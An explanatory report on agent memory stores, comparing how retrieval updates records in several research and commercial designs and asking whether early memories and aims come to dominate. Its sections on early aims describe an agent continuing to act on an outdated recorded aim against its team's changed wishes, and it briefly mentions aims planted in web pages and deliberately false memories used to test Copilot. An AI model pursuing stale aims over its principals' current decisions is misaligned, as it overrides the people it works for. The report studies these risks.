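# Retrieval reinforcement in AI agent memory: do early memories come to dominate?

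## How agents store and retrieve memories, and how retrieval can strengthen them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. The model works from its trained weights and its input, a limited amount of text called the context window, which is lost when a session ends. Many agents therefore keep a memory store, a collection of written records outside the model that they can consult in later sessions. In a step called retrieval, the agent's software selects a few of these records and places them in the model's input.

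Retrieving a memory usually leaves its stored record unchanged. In some designs, though, retrieval also resets the record's age, raises a counter or slows the record's expiry. Retrieval reinforcement means any rule under which retrieving or using a memory makes the agent more likely to keep it or retrieve it again. Such a rule creates a feedback loop, which could let a few memories from an agent's first days keep filling its input long after better ones exist.

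A memory store can save an agent from relearning facts and repeating mistakes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant without a store that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Suppose a coding agent with a store joins a software project and, in its first week, records the note "move the project off vendor X". Vendor X supplies the project's file storage. The note is an aim, meaning a recorded statement of something to bring about, regardless of who wrote it or why. It might record a decision by the team lead or a complaint after one bad invoice, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

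Commercial coding agents store notes like this. Anthropic's Claude Code writes itself notes on things such as ongoing work, deadlines and decisions, according to its memory documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*. OpenAI's *Memories* describes how its coding agent, Codex, turns earlier threads into files on preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls.

### From note to prompt and back

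Surveys describe a memory's life as a cycle. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides it into writing, management (merging, summarising, forgetting) and reading. The vendor X note goes through all three stages.

The agent first condenses raw events, such as a chat or an error log, into a record. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (Zeng, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared records stored as verbatim chunks of text, triples that link two entities by a relation, single-sentence facts, and summaries. The store also keeps metadata with the text, and Du suggests including a timestamp, a source, a task label and a confidence level. Reinforcement also requires a field that changes when the agent reads the memory. In *Generative Agents* (2023), an influential experiment in which a language model drove 25 characters in a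 simulated town, that field was the time the memory was last accessed, stored with its text and creation time.

Next, an embedding model converts the note into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Four weeks later, a developer asks the agent to add photo uploads to the app. The software embeds that request too and computes the note's relevance score, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The search returns the k memories with the highest scores, where k is a small number the designer fixes, and the software puts them in the prompt before the request. Zeng and colleagues call this top-k procedure the most straightforward retrieval method.

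Current agents also retrieve memories mainly by similarity of meaning, according to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025). But Du points out that the user's immediate request often makes a poor query. For example, "add photo uploads" does not mention vendor X, so the agent retrieves the note only if the embedding model places uploads near a remark about a storage supplier, or if the agent rewrites the request into a better query before searching.

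The model reads the retrieved notes with the request and carries out the task. A read-only store leaves its records unchanged, but in a reinforcing store the software edits the metadata of the records it returned, entering a new access time or adding one to a use count. The next search then runs over the edited records. A use count may record how often the store returned a memory, how often the model cited it, or how often it contributed to an answer, and these counts can differ considerably.

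### How a lookup raises a score

*Generative Agents* ranked memories by more than relevance. It also gave each one an importance score from 1 to 10, which the language model assigned at the moment of writing: "cleaning up the room" got a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. And it gave each one a recency score, equal to 0.995 raised to the power h, where h is the number of hours (simulated ones, in that town) since the last retrieval. Recency on this formula halves about every 138 hours, a little under six days. The software rescaled each of the scores so that the lowest in the store became 0 and the highest 1, and then added them with equal weights:

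score = recency + importance + relevance

The top-ranked memories that fitted in the context window went into the prompt.

Since h is measured from the last retrieval, not from when the memory was written, every retrieval resets it to zero. This recency refresh is also a feature of LangChain's ready-made time-weighted retriever. According to its documentation, *Time-weighted integration*, the retriever scores objects by recency and relevance alone and measures recency in hours since last access, so frequently accessed objects stay "fresh".

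An example shows how much the refresh can affect which notes reach the prompt. On day 29, two notes score close to the cut-off for the last place. The vendor X note is 672 hours old, and the agent last retrieved it the day before. The other note, "photo uploads must go through the storage wrapper", is 336 hours old, and the agent has never retrieved it. The importance and relevance figures below are invented. Recency follows the formula, assuming that recency scores in the store already span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes them little.

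| Note | Importance | Relevance | Recency if age runs from writing | Total | Recency if age runs from last retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move off vendor X | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.99 |
| Use the storage wrapper | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 1.39 |

The refresh moves the older, less relevant memory above the wrapper note. When recency and relevance have equal weights, going from the stalest memory in the store to the freshest adds exactly as much to the score as going from the least relevant to the most relevant.

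But the formula doesn't favour memories for being written early. If the agent had retrieved the wrapper note yesterday, that note would have had the same recency score of 0.89 and ranked first, and a new memory starts with the maximum recency score. Any advantage for early memories must therefore come from their history. In the first days, the store holds fewer notes than the prompt has room for, so every search returns all of them, and each note accumulates retrievals regardless of how useful it is. This head start fades after a few weeks of disuse if retrieval only refreshes recency, but a use count that never decays preserves it. Urn models, which describe self-reinforcing draws mathematically, show when such a lead lasts.

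### Ranking, survival and promotion

Reinforcement can affect whether a memory stays in the store, as well as where it ranks in search results. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), each memory has a forgetting curve, a formula by which its retention falls over time. Each access raises the memory's strength, a parameter that slows this decline. If retention drops far enough, the memory passes from active through several intermediate states to forgotten.

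Orogat and Mansour (2026) argue for designs of this kind in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*. In their example, a user asks for a project deadline every week, but the store still evicts the deadline because of its age while keeping a record about lunch preferences. They call for "state-modifying retrieval", in which every read raises the priority of the records it returns. They treat frequent retrieval as evidence that a memory is valuable. That is reasonable when the user's own questions drive the retrievals, but much less so when a memory keeps coming up because earlier retrievals raised its ranking.

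Orogat and Mansour compared five families of agent memory systems and found that none of them update memories when retrieving them. Only *Generative Agents*, which they listed separately, updated anything on retrieval. Their comparison leaves out SuperLocalMemory and LangChain's retriever, so reinforcement is less rare than their table implies. Read-only retrieval still seems to be the norm, so what follows about reinforcement applies to a minority of designs.

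Promotion takes a memory out of the ranking and puts it into text that the agent loads in every session. *Memory Tax* (2026), which classifies the retrieval mechanisms of memory systems, calls this "persistence" and distinguishes it from scoring, keyword matching and following links between records. Claude Code, for example, starts each conversation by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed notes only on demand. If the vendor X note has a line in that index, the model reads the line even when the task is to fix a typo. In Claude Code, Claude decides what to save and how to keep the index short. Reinforcement would affect promotion if notes were given a line in the index because they had high use counts. Promotion can also make retrieval logs misleading, because the agent doesn't need to look up a promoted memory and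 its retrieval count may not rise even though its text appears in every prompt.

In some designs, a memory's ranking and its survival affect each other. A memory that ranks low is not retrieved, gains no strength and eventually expires. Well before then, it can become inaccessible because its rank has declined, even though the record still exists. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting". Designers can counter it with exploration, which means deliberately retrieving rarely used memories so that the agent can learn how useful they are. *MEMOIR* (2026) strengthens memories that seem to have contributed to an answer and adds a bonus for those it has rarely shown.

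### What it means for a memory to dominate

A memory might dominate a store by taking a large share of the retrievals or by surviving while others expire. It might also dominate the agent's conduct, which matters most to anyone relying on the agent and is the hardest to measure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes a similar separation with a series of four gates: preservation (survival), access (retrieval), and then utilization and effect, which both concern what the model does with a record once it has it. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, likewise ask whether a system merely recalls a memory or whether the memory causally improves later behaviour.

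A memory can dominate in one of these senses but not another. For example, the agent could retrieve the vendor X note in four tasks out of ten and disregard it each time because the tasks have nothing to do with suppliers. It could also retrieve the note only once in a year, when it picks a new storage library, and that retrieval could determine the project's architecture.

Share of retrievals is the easiest of the senses to measure. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of memories receives a large share of retrievals. In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) found that a small set of states can account for a large fraction of all access. They argue that this imbalance matters because rarely retrieved states get less room in the model's input, which lets errors about them accumulate.

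The Gini coefficient, best known for measuring income inequality, is a common measure of concentration. It is the sum of the differences in retrievals between every pair of memories, divided by the number of memories times the total number of retrievals. If an agent has made 100 retrievals from a store of five memories and each memory received 20, the coefficient is 0. If the counts are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, the ten pairwise differences add up to 250, and 250 divided by 5 × 100 gives 0.5. If one memory received all 100, the coefficient is 0.8, the highest value possible with five memories. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of memories grows.

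The coefficient depends on whether the count includes memories that the agent never retrieved. If a store holds five memories with retrieval counts of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, adding five that were never retrieved raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, although no retrieval has changed. The value is also the same whether the 60 retrievals went to the vendor X note from the first week or to a note from yesterday, so a high value cannot by itself show that early memories are ahead. A memory may also come up often because it is useful. A project's build command, for example, probably should account for a large share of retrievals. Lock-in is the narrower and more troubling condition in which an early lead in retrieval persists even though other memories would serve as well or better. Detecting it requires knowing how useful the neglected memories would have been.

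### Early memories and early aims

The question of whether early memories come to dominate therefore has two parts: whether retrieval reinforcement favours them more than their usefulness justifies and, if it does, whether that matters when the memory is an aim.

The second part needs its own evidence because an aim can become entrenched without any change to a memory's access time or use count. An outdated fact, such as an old server address, tends to cause an error that somebody notices, whereas an aim leads the agent to do more work towards it. If the agent starts to replace vendor X's components, it will write new notes about the replacement, each close in meaning to the original record. Du describes the general pattern as a loop in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written shapes its later decisions. In one of Du's examples, an agent wrongly concludes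 that a certain call to an outside service always fails, avoids that call from then on, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

*Generative Agents* describes a character, Isabella, who started with the intent to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited the people she met and decorated the café, and five characters came at the scheduled time. An initial aim can evidently guide an agent's conduct, but the party doesn't show how much the recency refresh contributed, because it might also have happened with a memory store that never updated anything on access. No published study appears to have followed an aim from an early note through reinforced retrieval to later conduct. Existing evidence covers separate steps in this process, so any conclusion about the whole process is an inference.

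## Update rules in published memory designs

Designers of agent memory usually publish the rule by which a retrieval changes a record, often with its constants, so readers can calculate how much an early memory gains from being retrieved often. Some rules reset a clock, as the recency refresh in *Generative Agents* does. Others raise a count or a strength that never decreases. The difference matters for early memories because resetting a clock erases the effect of previous retrievals. An hour after its last retrieval, a memory retrieved a hundred times has the same recency score as one retrieved once. With a count, the other 99 retrievals still matter, but how much depends on whether the software uses the number to rank search results or only to decide what to delete.

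### Resetting the clock

Suppose the vendor X note has a relevance of 0.6 to a request, and the agent last retrieved it an hour ago. A note about the upload size limit has a relevance of 0.8, but the agent last retrieved it 240 hours ago. If the two are equally important, and leaving out the rescaling step, the *Generative Agents* formula gives the vendor X note 0.995 + 0.6 = 1.595 and the size-limit note 0.30 + 0.8 = 1.10. With the other figures unchanged, the size-limit note would score lower after about 46 hours without a retrieval.

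A new memory doesn't have this problem, because it starts at full recency. If the developer had recorded the size limit a minute ago, that note would score 1.8 and come first. It would fall behind only if other requests kept retrieving the vendor X note for two days and none retrieved the size limit. The advantage from retrieval is also limited, because recency can't exceed 1 and a second retrieval a minute after the first adds almost nothing. Since the software keeps every memory, a note that hasn't been retrieved for a while can still come back when a request matches it closely enough, or when the vendor X note hasn't been retrieved for a while either.

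Rescaling can change the result in either direction. If the relevance scores in the store run only from 0.5 to 0.8, stretching them to the range 0 to 1 turns a gap of 0.2 into one of 0.67, and the vendor X note stays ahead by 1.33 to 1.30. In a young store, rescaling stretches the recency scores. After one day the stalest memory still has a raw recency of 0.89, but rescaling makes it 0, and a memory retrieved just now gets 1. The refresh therefore has the most effect in an agent's first days. Every memory is an early one at that point, so the refresh affects which early notes get ahead of the others but gives none of them a lasting lead over later notes. LangChain's retriever adds the raw scores, so the earlier sums without rescaling hold there if the decay rate is 0.005 an hour.

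*Generative Agents* uses a recency score to keep events from a moment ago, or from this morning, in the agent's "attentional sphere". Measuring age from the event itself would achieve that. The paper instead measures it from the last retrieval, so a month-old event that the agent recalled this morning gets the same recency score as one that happened this morning. The paper gives no separate reason for this choice.

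The characters in that experiment could also keep an old idea recent without retrieving the original record again. Two or three times a day, once the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the software had the model write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from retrieved memories. It stored each reflection as a new memory, so an intention from the first day could appear in a reflection on the tenth and start again at full recency. This would happen even in a store that never updated anything on retrieval.

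According to the review *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme. That seems to conflict with Orogat and Mansour's finding that none of the five families they compared update memories on retrieval. The discrepancy may arise partly because developers copy the score but leave out the refresh. One example is Mesa-LLM, a library for simulations with language-model agents. Its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* names the *Generative Agents* scoring as its inspiration, but computes a memory's age from the step at which the agent stored it. Changing that one variable removes the loop, so we can't tell whether a system reinforces memories just from its use of the *Generative Agents* score.

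### Counting recalls

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built a memory for SiliconFriend, a chatbot meant as a long-term companion. Each memory has a retention

R = exp(−t/S)

where t is the time since the chatbot stored or last recalled the memory and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. When the memory comes up in conversation, the software adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0, so the rule combines a recency refresh with a count. Taking t in days, a memory that the chatbot has never recalled has a retention of about 0.05 after three days. One with five recalls behind it (S = 6) still has 0.61 three days after the last of them.

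The search ignores these numbers and ranks memories only by similarity of meaning. Strength affects only what the software forgets, since it is less likely to drop a memory with higher retention. Frequent recall therefore doesn't raise a memory's rank in the results, but it does make the memory more likely to remain in the store after weaker ones are dropped.

A new memory starts at full retention, the same level as an old, often-recalled memory that has just been recalled again, but it fades faster. After one day without a recall, the new memory's retention is 0.37, while that of an old memory with S = 6 is 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe no upper limit on S and no way for it to fall, so a memory recalled often in its first month keeps fading more slowly however little anyone needs it later.

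The paper's reason for the rule is that a companion seems more natural if it forgets old things that rarely come up. The paper calls the model exploratory and highly simplified, and it makes forgetting optional. This reason doesn't apply to the coding agents that might hold a note about vendor X, because they have little need to seem natural.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, which is designed for coding agents, has more practical reasons for forgetting: irrelevant memories dilute search results, each stored vector takes up about 3 kilobytes, and old memories crowd recent ones out of the prompt. The last of these is the very worry about early memories, and the remedy is to let memories expire unless the agent uses them. The retention formula is the same as MemoryBank's, but strength is now

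S = α · log(1 + a) + terms for importance, confirmations and emotional salience

where a is the number of accesses, α is 2 in the published test, and a fixed minimum keeps S from falling too low. The logarithm makes each access count for less than the one before. With natural logarithms, which fit the published results, the first access adds 1.39 to the strength and the hundredth adds 0.02.

In a 30-day simulation with 170 facts, the 20 "hot" facts, accessed daily, ended with an average strength of 11.28, against 1.69 for the 100 "cold" facts accessed once at the start. This 6.7-fold difference overstates the effect of access, because the hot facts also had higher importance scores and more confirmations. By the formula, access accounts for about 5.5 points of the 9.6-point difference.

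This design measures time in hours and deletes a memory when its retention falls to 0.05. A cold fact reaches that level about 5 hours after its last access and a hot one after 34, so a fact that a developer's agent consults every working day wouldn't survive a weekend. The simulation also had 50 "warm" facts, accessed every third day, which by the same arithmetic should be deleted 20 hours after each access, before the next one. With these constants, old, frequently used memories don't accumulate. A memory would need more than a trillion accesses to survive a week without use on access count alone.

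The design also makes memories from less trusted sources decay faster, and a memory from a wholly untrusted source decays three times as fast as one from a fully trusted source. It can store a fading memory's vector at lower precision, which lowers that memory's ranking under the paper's distance measure. By default, though, the current release stores every vector at full precision, so rankings don't change in this way. Access history does control a gradual switch between two similarity formulas, but nothing in the description suggests that the switch favours frequently used facts.

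Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) chose a steeper rule for NMAFC, the system they describe in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*. Every fact has a weight that starts at 1 and decays with each turn of conversation. Each retrieval resets the weight to 1 and multiplies the fact's future decay rate by exp(−0.15), or about 0.86, so the reductions compound. A fact about current activities falls below the pruning threshold after 46 turns if the system has never retrieved it, and after 206 turns if the system has retrieved it ten times.

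The table shows how long a memory lasts after its last retrieval under each of these rules, extended to larger counts. The MemoryBank figures use days for t and assume that the software drops a memory when its retention falls to 0.05, since the paper gives no threshold. The SuperLocalMemory figures assume a fact as unimportant and unconfirmed as the cold ones in the simulation.

| Retrievals so far | MemoryBank (days) | SuperLocalMemory (hours) | NMAFC (turns) |
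|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 33 | 15 | 206 |
| 30 | 93 | 21 | 4,145 |
| 50 | 153 | 24 | about 83,000 |

The columns use different units, so it is best to compare values within each column. Between the first retrieval and the fiftieth, survival time grows about fivefold in SuperLocalMemory, 25-fold in MemoryBank and more than 1,500-fold in NMAFC. All these designs draw on the same psychological findings about forgetting and rehearsal, but they translate them into logarithmic, linear and exponential growth. Memories retrieved often early on would be close to permanent under NMAFC's rule, while their advantage would be barely noticeable under SuperLocalMemory's.

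NMAFC, however, barely penalizes facts that go unreinforced. Pruning moves a fact from a working tier to an archive, but every query searches both, and the default ranking ignores weight. A fact with 50 retrievals therefore has almost no advantage over one that was pruned months ago. NMAFC combines the steepest reinforcement in the table with the mildest penalty, and a designer who adopted the same rule but deleted pruned facts would get a very different system.

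Edogun and colleagues' software assigns each fact a type at the start, and that type can matter more than any number of retrievals. Core anchors, such as statements about who the user is, never decay, because the designers hold that such a fact shouldn't expire just because nobody mentioned it. Ephemeral facts last about three turns without a retrieval, and only about 15 after ten retrievals. "Move the project off vendor X" could plausibly go into either class, or into the middle one for current activities. If it were classed as an anchor, it would stay in the working tier permanently, even if it were never retrieved.

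Information can also bypass the forgetting curve in MemoryBank and SuperLocalMemory. SiliconFriend's prompt always includes a global summary of past events and a portrait of the user, both condensed from daily summaries, along with the memories the search returned. SuperLocalMemory takes patterns that it has seen at least five times and is confident enough in, and turns them into up to 1,500 tokens of standing instructions that it loads at the start of each session. An early aim included in the summary, portrait or instructions could still reach the model after the original note had expired.

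### Counts that affect ranking

An access count affects retrieval more directly when the search uses it. *Digital Life Project* (2023), which gave animated 3D characters memories and personalities, applied the idea of a forgetting curve to search. It calculates a memory's forgetting rate partly from the number of times the character has accessed it, then combines that rate with similarity of meaning to score the memory. The stated purpose was to make relevant events easier to find as the store grows. In MemoryBank, by contrast, two memories equally close in meaning to the conversation are equally likely to reach the prompt as long as both exist.

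Sun (2026), in *MemX*, a memory system for assistants that run on the user's own machine, lets retrieval affect the ranking through both a clock and a count. The weights are 0.45 for similarity, 0.25 for recency, 0.10 for importance and 0.05 for frequency. Recency halves every 30 days after the last retrieval. The frequency factor is

ln(c + 1) / 10, up to a maximum of 1

where c is the number of times a search has returned the memory. Sun chose the logarithm to prevent heavily used memories from dominating the score.

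These numbers limit the effect of retrieval count. A memory retrieved 100 times gains 0.023, about as much as another memory loses in four idle days. Reaching the maximum of 0.05 would take about 22,000 retrievals, whereas a single retrieval after 30 idle days restores 0.125. New memories use their creation time as their last retrieval time, so they start with full recency and are never more than 0.05 behind on frequency. If often-retrieved old memories do dominate the results in MemX, the recency score is a more likely cause than the retrieval count. Some commercial products also limit the effect of recency. According to Mem0's *memory decay for long running agents*, the company's re-ranking multiplies a recent memory's score by at most 1.5 and an idle one's by at least 0.3.

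Sun's MemX counts how often a search returns a memory separately from how often somebody opens it, and uses only the search count for ranking. The search count rises whenever a memory appears in the results, whether or not the assistant uses it, so it overstates how often the memory was "useful in search", which is what Sun says it reflects. A note about vendor X that turned up in forty irrelevant searches would have a count of forty. MemX also returns at most one memory for each combination of type and tags, which might be a better safeguard. Five notes about replacing vendor X would take up only one place in the results if they all had the same type and tags.

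### Approval, correction and suppression

Sun and Zeng (2025), in *H-MEM*, object that rules based on recall alone ignore changes of mind. In their example, a user who was enthusiastic about skiing comes to dislike it. A recall-based rule would strengthen the old preference every time skiing came up, including when the user complained about it. H-MEM instead adjusts a memory's weight according to how the user reacts after the model uses it in an answer. Approval raises the weight and a rebuttal lowers it. If the user gives no clear reaction, the weight decays along the ordinary forgetting curve.

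Unlike the other designs, this one attaches each memory's weight to its text after the search, as a confidence level for the model to consider. The search itself uses similarity of meaning, going down through four levels from broad domains to individual episodes, so heavy approval doesn't make a memory appear more often. It may make the model give the memory more weight when it does appear, which could be worse than frequent retrieval if the memory records an aim.

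The software multiplies the weight by a factor that a language model generates, but Sun and Zeng give no formula or maximum for the factor, so it is unclear whether that gain has a limit. If each approval multiplied the weight by 1.2, ten approvals would raise it to about six times its original value. Sun and Zeng also don't say how a new memory's starting weight compares with an old memory's weight. Their search passes ten memories to the model, and a user who replies "great, thanks" is approving the answer, which may have drawn on only one of them. If the software credits every memory in the prompt, and the vendor X note is there when the agent correctly adds photo uploads, the note gains weight without having contributed to the work.

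H-MEM's rule is the only one of these in which using a memory can lower its weight. Suppose the agent retrieves a note that the team is leaving vendor X, and the team lead replies, "we're staying with vendor X after all". H-MEM lowers the note's weight, while MemoryBank would add 1 to its strength because it was retrieved. Feedback doesn't eliminate the reinforcement loop, though. *MEMOIR* points out that when memories are rewarded for good answers, those the agent already retrieves get more chances to earn credit.

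Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, makes the most ambitious case for reinforcement. Logan argues that every lookup must change what the agent can easily find later, as human recall does, so that fragments in regular use stabilise and contradictory ones recede. The system that Logan tested raises the standing of the memories it returns and lowers that of memories that narrowly miss the results. Under a recency refresh, a near miss only continues to age. In Logan's system, a newer note that was nearly as relevant as the vendor X note would also lose standing in every search where it ranked just behind it.

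This system also merges a new fragment into an existing record when the two are similar enough, and strengthens that record. An agent that writes several notes about progress on leaving vendor X might reinforce the original aim simply by working on it. Logan warns in general terms that facts can slowly become distorted if feedback loops reinforce incorrect memories, and recommends logging each memory's origin and reinforcement history so that somebody can reverse a runaway update. Logan withholds implementation details, so the size of the boosts and penalties is as hard to calculate as that of H-MEM's adjustments.

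### Tests that left out the loop

The published formulas show that retrieving a memory can affect whether it is later retrieved or kept, but not how strong the effect is in use, because that depends on what people ask the agent to do. The 46-hour figure for *Generative Agents*, for instance, means little unless we know how often unrelated requests retrieve the same old note. Most of the designers' own evaluations didn't measure this, because they kept the feedback from operating or tested something else.

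The simulation in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* fixed the daily, three-day and one-off access patterns in advance, so it shows how access affects a memory's strength but not how strength affects later access. Zhong and colleagues used ten days of simulated conversations with 15 virtual users and asked 194 questions to test whether SiliconFriend could recall the right things and answer suitably. This tests the memory as a whole, and a chatbot could do well on it whether or not a few memories had grown much stronger than the rest. Sun and Zeng removed H-MEM's hierarchy and retrieval method to see what each contributed, but they did not test the feedback rule in this way.

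Edogun and colleagues switched reinforcement off when they tested their system on 1,985 questions. Each search can return up to 20 facts, and the system would normally restore the weight and raise the count of every one, whether or not it held the answer. By question 900, the previous 899 questions would have shaped the store. The researchers therefore discarded the pending updates, which kept the store byte-for-byte identical. This is sound practice for comparing two systems, and they state explicitly that counts left by a benchmark would reflect the benchmark rather than real use. However, their accuracy figures don't measure what reinforcement does over months.

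Logan's evaluation comes closest to testing whether early memories dominate. In each of 40 scenarios, the system received a fact, then a correction, and then a question about the current state. A language model acting as judge rated Logan's system better in 38 scenarios and a conventional similarity search, which had its own bonus for newer text, better in one. So a system with strong reinforcement did not stay fixed on the first version of a fact, which counts against the idea that such rules always favour whatever came first. But the scenarios didn't include weeks of retrievals before the correction, so the old version had no chance to build up a lead. Logan's system also differed from the conventional one in several other ways, including links between memories and its handling of time, any of which might have produced the result.

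## Use counts and expiry in deployed agents

Some deployed agents also reinforce memories, keeping or promoting them partly because the agent has used them before. These include OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Codex counts a use when its model cites a memory in an answer, while OpenClaw counts one when a search returns a memory. GitHub doesn't describe a use count for Copilot, but Copilot can restart a memory's deletion timer after checking and using the memory.

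### Codex: citations and a 30-day window

Codex keeps memories only if the user turns the feature on. By default, once a session has been idle for six hours, a model can condense it into a memory record, which may hold several decisions, preferences and lessons. A later consolidation step selects some of these records, and another model merges them into the files that future sessions read. One of those files is a summary that Codex adds to the model's instructions at the start of each session. It adds at most 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), according to *Memory Lifecycle Management*, an independent guide to the feature.

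Codex instructs the model to end its final reply with a block citing any memory files it used, as the Chinese-language walkthrough *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现* explains. The software uses this block to identify the sessions the memories came from, then adds 1 to the `usage_count` of each session's record and sets its `last_usage` to the current time. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) shows that Codex began recording usage on 25 February 2026 and using it in selection the next day.

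OpenAI's notes in the Codex code repository, as they stood in late April 2026, give the selection rule for consolidation:

1. Ignore any memory whose `last_usage` is more than `max_unused_days` ago.
2. If a memory has no `last_usage`, go by the date Codex generated it.
3. Rank the remaining memories by `usage_count`, and break ties by the most recent date.
4. Keep as many from the top as the limit allows.

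Without the fallback to the generation date, a memory that the model had never cited would have no date to compare with the window, so it could not get into the files where the model might first cite it. The fallback gives a new memory as long to be cited for the first time as an old one has to be cited again.

Accounts differ on how long a memory can go uncited before it drops out. *Memory Lifecycle Management* lists a default of 60 days and a limit of 200 memories. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, in a copy from April 2026, gives a default of 30 days, adjustable from 0 to 365, and a limit of 256 memories. The official figures are preferable. A note that the model cites every six weeks would survive under the 60-day default but drop out under the 30-day one.

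A single citation a month therefore keeps a memory eligible indefinitely, and a hundred citations extend its eligibility no longer than one does. This differs from MemoryBank, where each recall slows forgetting. In Codex the citation count affects only rank, where it comes first and dates only break ties. Suppose one place is left. A record from the first week has 12 citations, the latest 25 days ago. Another has two, both from yesterday, and a third, written this morning, has none. The first-week record takes the place because it has the most citations. If the model doesn't cite it in the next five days, it becomes ineligible.

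Such competition is probably rare. A developer whose sessions yield four memories a day produces 120 in a 30-day window, which leaves 136 of the 256 places for older memories still in use. As long as every eligible memory fits, the use count excludes nothing. It doesn't set the merge order either, because Codex merges the latest records first. The ranking would start to matter if a developer generated nine or more memories a day or lowered the limit. At the extreme, 256 memories that were each cited every month would exclude every new one, so the new ones could never get a first citation. This would be lock-in if the excluded memories were just as useful.

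A more ordinary problem is that Codex counts uses for a session's whole record, not for each note in it. If the session that produced the vendor X note also recorded the project's build command, every citation of that record for the build command also keeps the vendor X note eligible.

Dropping a record doesn't necessarily remove its contents from later prompts. Codex deletes the record's own summary file but leaves the consolidating model to edit the merged files, using a list of changes. According to *Memory Lifecycle Management*, that model deletes only the evidence that the dropped sessions supported. If later sessions also mention leaving vendor X, that aim could remain in the merged files after its original record is dropped.

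### OpenClaw: search hits and promotion

OpenClaw writes notes into a separate file each day, and a feature called dreaming decides which notes to copy into MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term memory file. The feature's documentation, *Dreaming*, described it as off by default in a June 2026 version and on by default in the late November 2026 version, so the feedback now operates for users who never turned it on.

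When a search returns a note, OpenClaw records a recall. Searches that a person types at the command line count as well, so a developer who keeps looking up the vendor X note by hand brings it closer to promotion. By default the software scores the candidates at 3 a.m. each night, using these weights in the November documentation:

| Signal | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | Average quality of the match when a search returned the note |
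| Frequency | 0.24 | Number of signals, from searches and from daily processing of notes |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | Number of different interactive queries that returned the note |
| Recency | 0.15 | Freshness, with a half-life of 14 days |
| Consolidation | 0.10 | Recurrence over several days |
| Conceptual richness | 0.06 | Density of concept tags |

Two earlier stages of the nightly run can slightly raise a note's score. A note then needs a score of at least 0.75, at least three recalls and at least three different queries to reach MEMORY.md, according to the November copy of OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference page for the memory commands. The page also lists a maximum age of 30 days.

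Frequency, query diversity and consolidation all rise when a note comes up repeatedly, and together they make up 0.49 of the score. Without the boost, a note that scores zero on all three can reach at most 0.51, however fresh and relevant it is. A note with zero relevance can reach at most 0.70, so repetition isn't sufficient either.

The minimum of three different queries stops a note from qualifying through one question asked every morning. The June version was looser, since it counted the same query again on a different day. But the minimum does little against a broadly worded note, which matches many different queries. Relevance is a better safeguard there, because a note that turns up in forty loosely related searches scores higher on frequency but lower on average match quality. The age limit also restricts how long an early note can build up recalls before promotion, although recalls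 come easily while the store is small.

Dreaming can learn from transcripts of past conversations, but OpenClaw first strips out any text it has marked as recalled. If it treated retrieved notes as new material, each retrieval could create another copy of the memory. An agent's paraphrase of a recalled note might still get through, because the agent's lines are eligible and the documentation describes removing only the marked text. A separate filter bars candidates from untrusted sources. It should catch an aim planted in a web page, but not one that the owner or the agent recorded.

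Once a note is in MEMORY.md, it can stay there without being used. A model reviews the file when it adds new candidates and may merge entries or replace outdated ones, but otherwise the software preserves them word for word. The software also rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. This limit prevents a sudden loss, but five nights of removals at the maximum would still leave less than a quarter of the original entries. Removing that many would require a steady supply of notes that merge with old entries or contradict them, or a file close to its size limit. An early aim that nothing contradicts could stay for a long time without being retrieved again, whereas in Codex the equivalent record would need a citation every month to stay.

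### Copilot: checking a fact before using it

Copilot deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. GitHub's documentation adds that the timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. To validate a fact about a code repository, Copilot checks the lines of code it cited as evidence when it saved the fact.

GitHub (2026) explained the design in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, published in January. At that time, each session began by loading the most recent memories for the repository. If the cited code still supported a memory and the agent found it useful, the agent was supposed to store it again, which refreshed its timestamp. This affects retrieval as well as expiry, because a refreshed memory is more likely to be among the most recent when the next session starts. New memories also have recent timestamps, so old ones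 have no lasting priority over them. But an old memory that is no longer among the most recent doesn't load, so the agent can't check and renew it. GitHub said it planned to add search and weighted prioritisation, so the loading rule may have changed since.

GitHub tested the checks by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case the agents found the contradiction and corrected the memory. This is good evidence that the checks catch false statements of fact, but an aim is harder to check. If the vendor X note cites the lines that call vendor X's storage service, those lines will keep supporting the note until somebody completes the move, even if the team no longer wants to leave. For personal preferences, which may cite the user's own words, Copilot judges whether the preference still applies.

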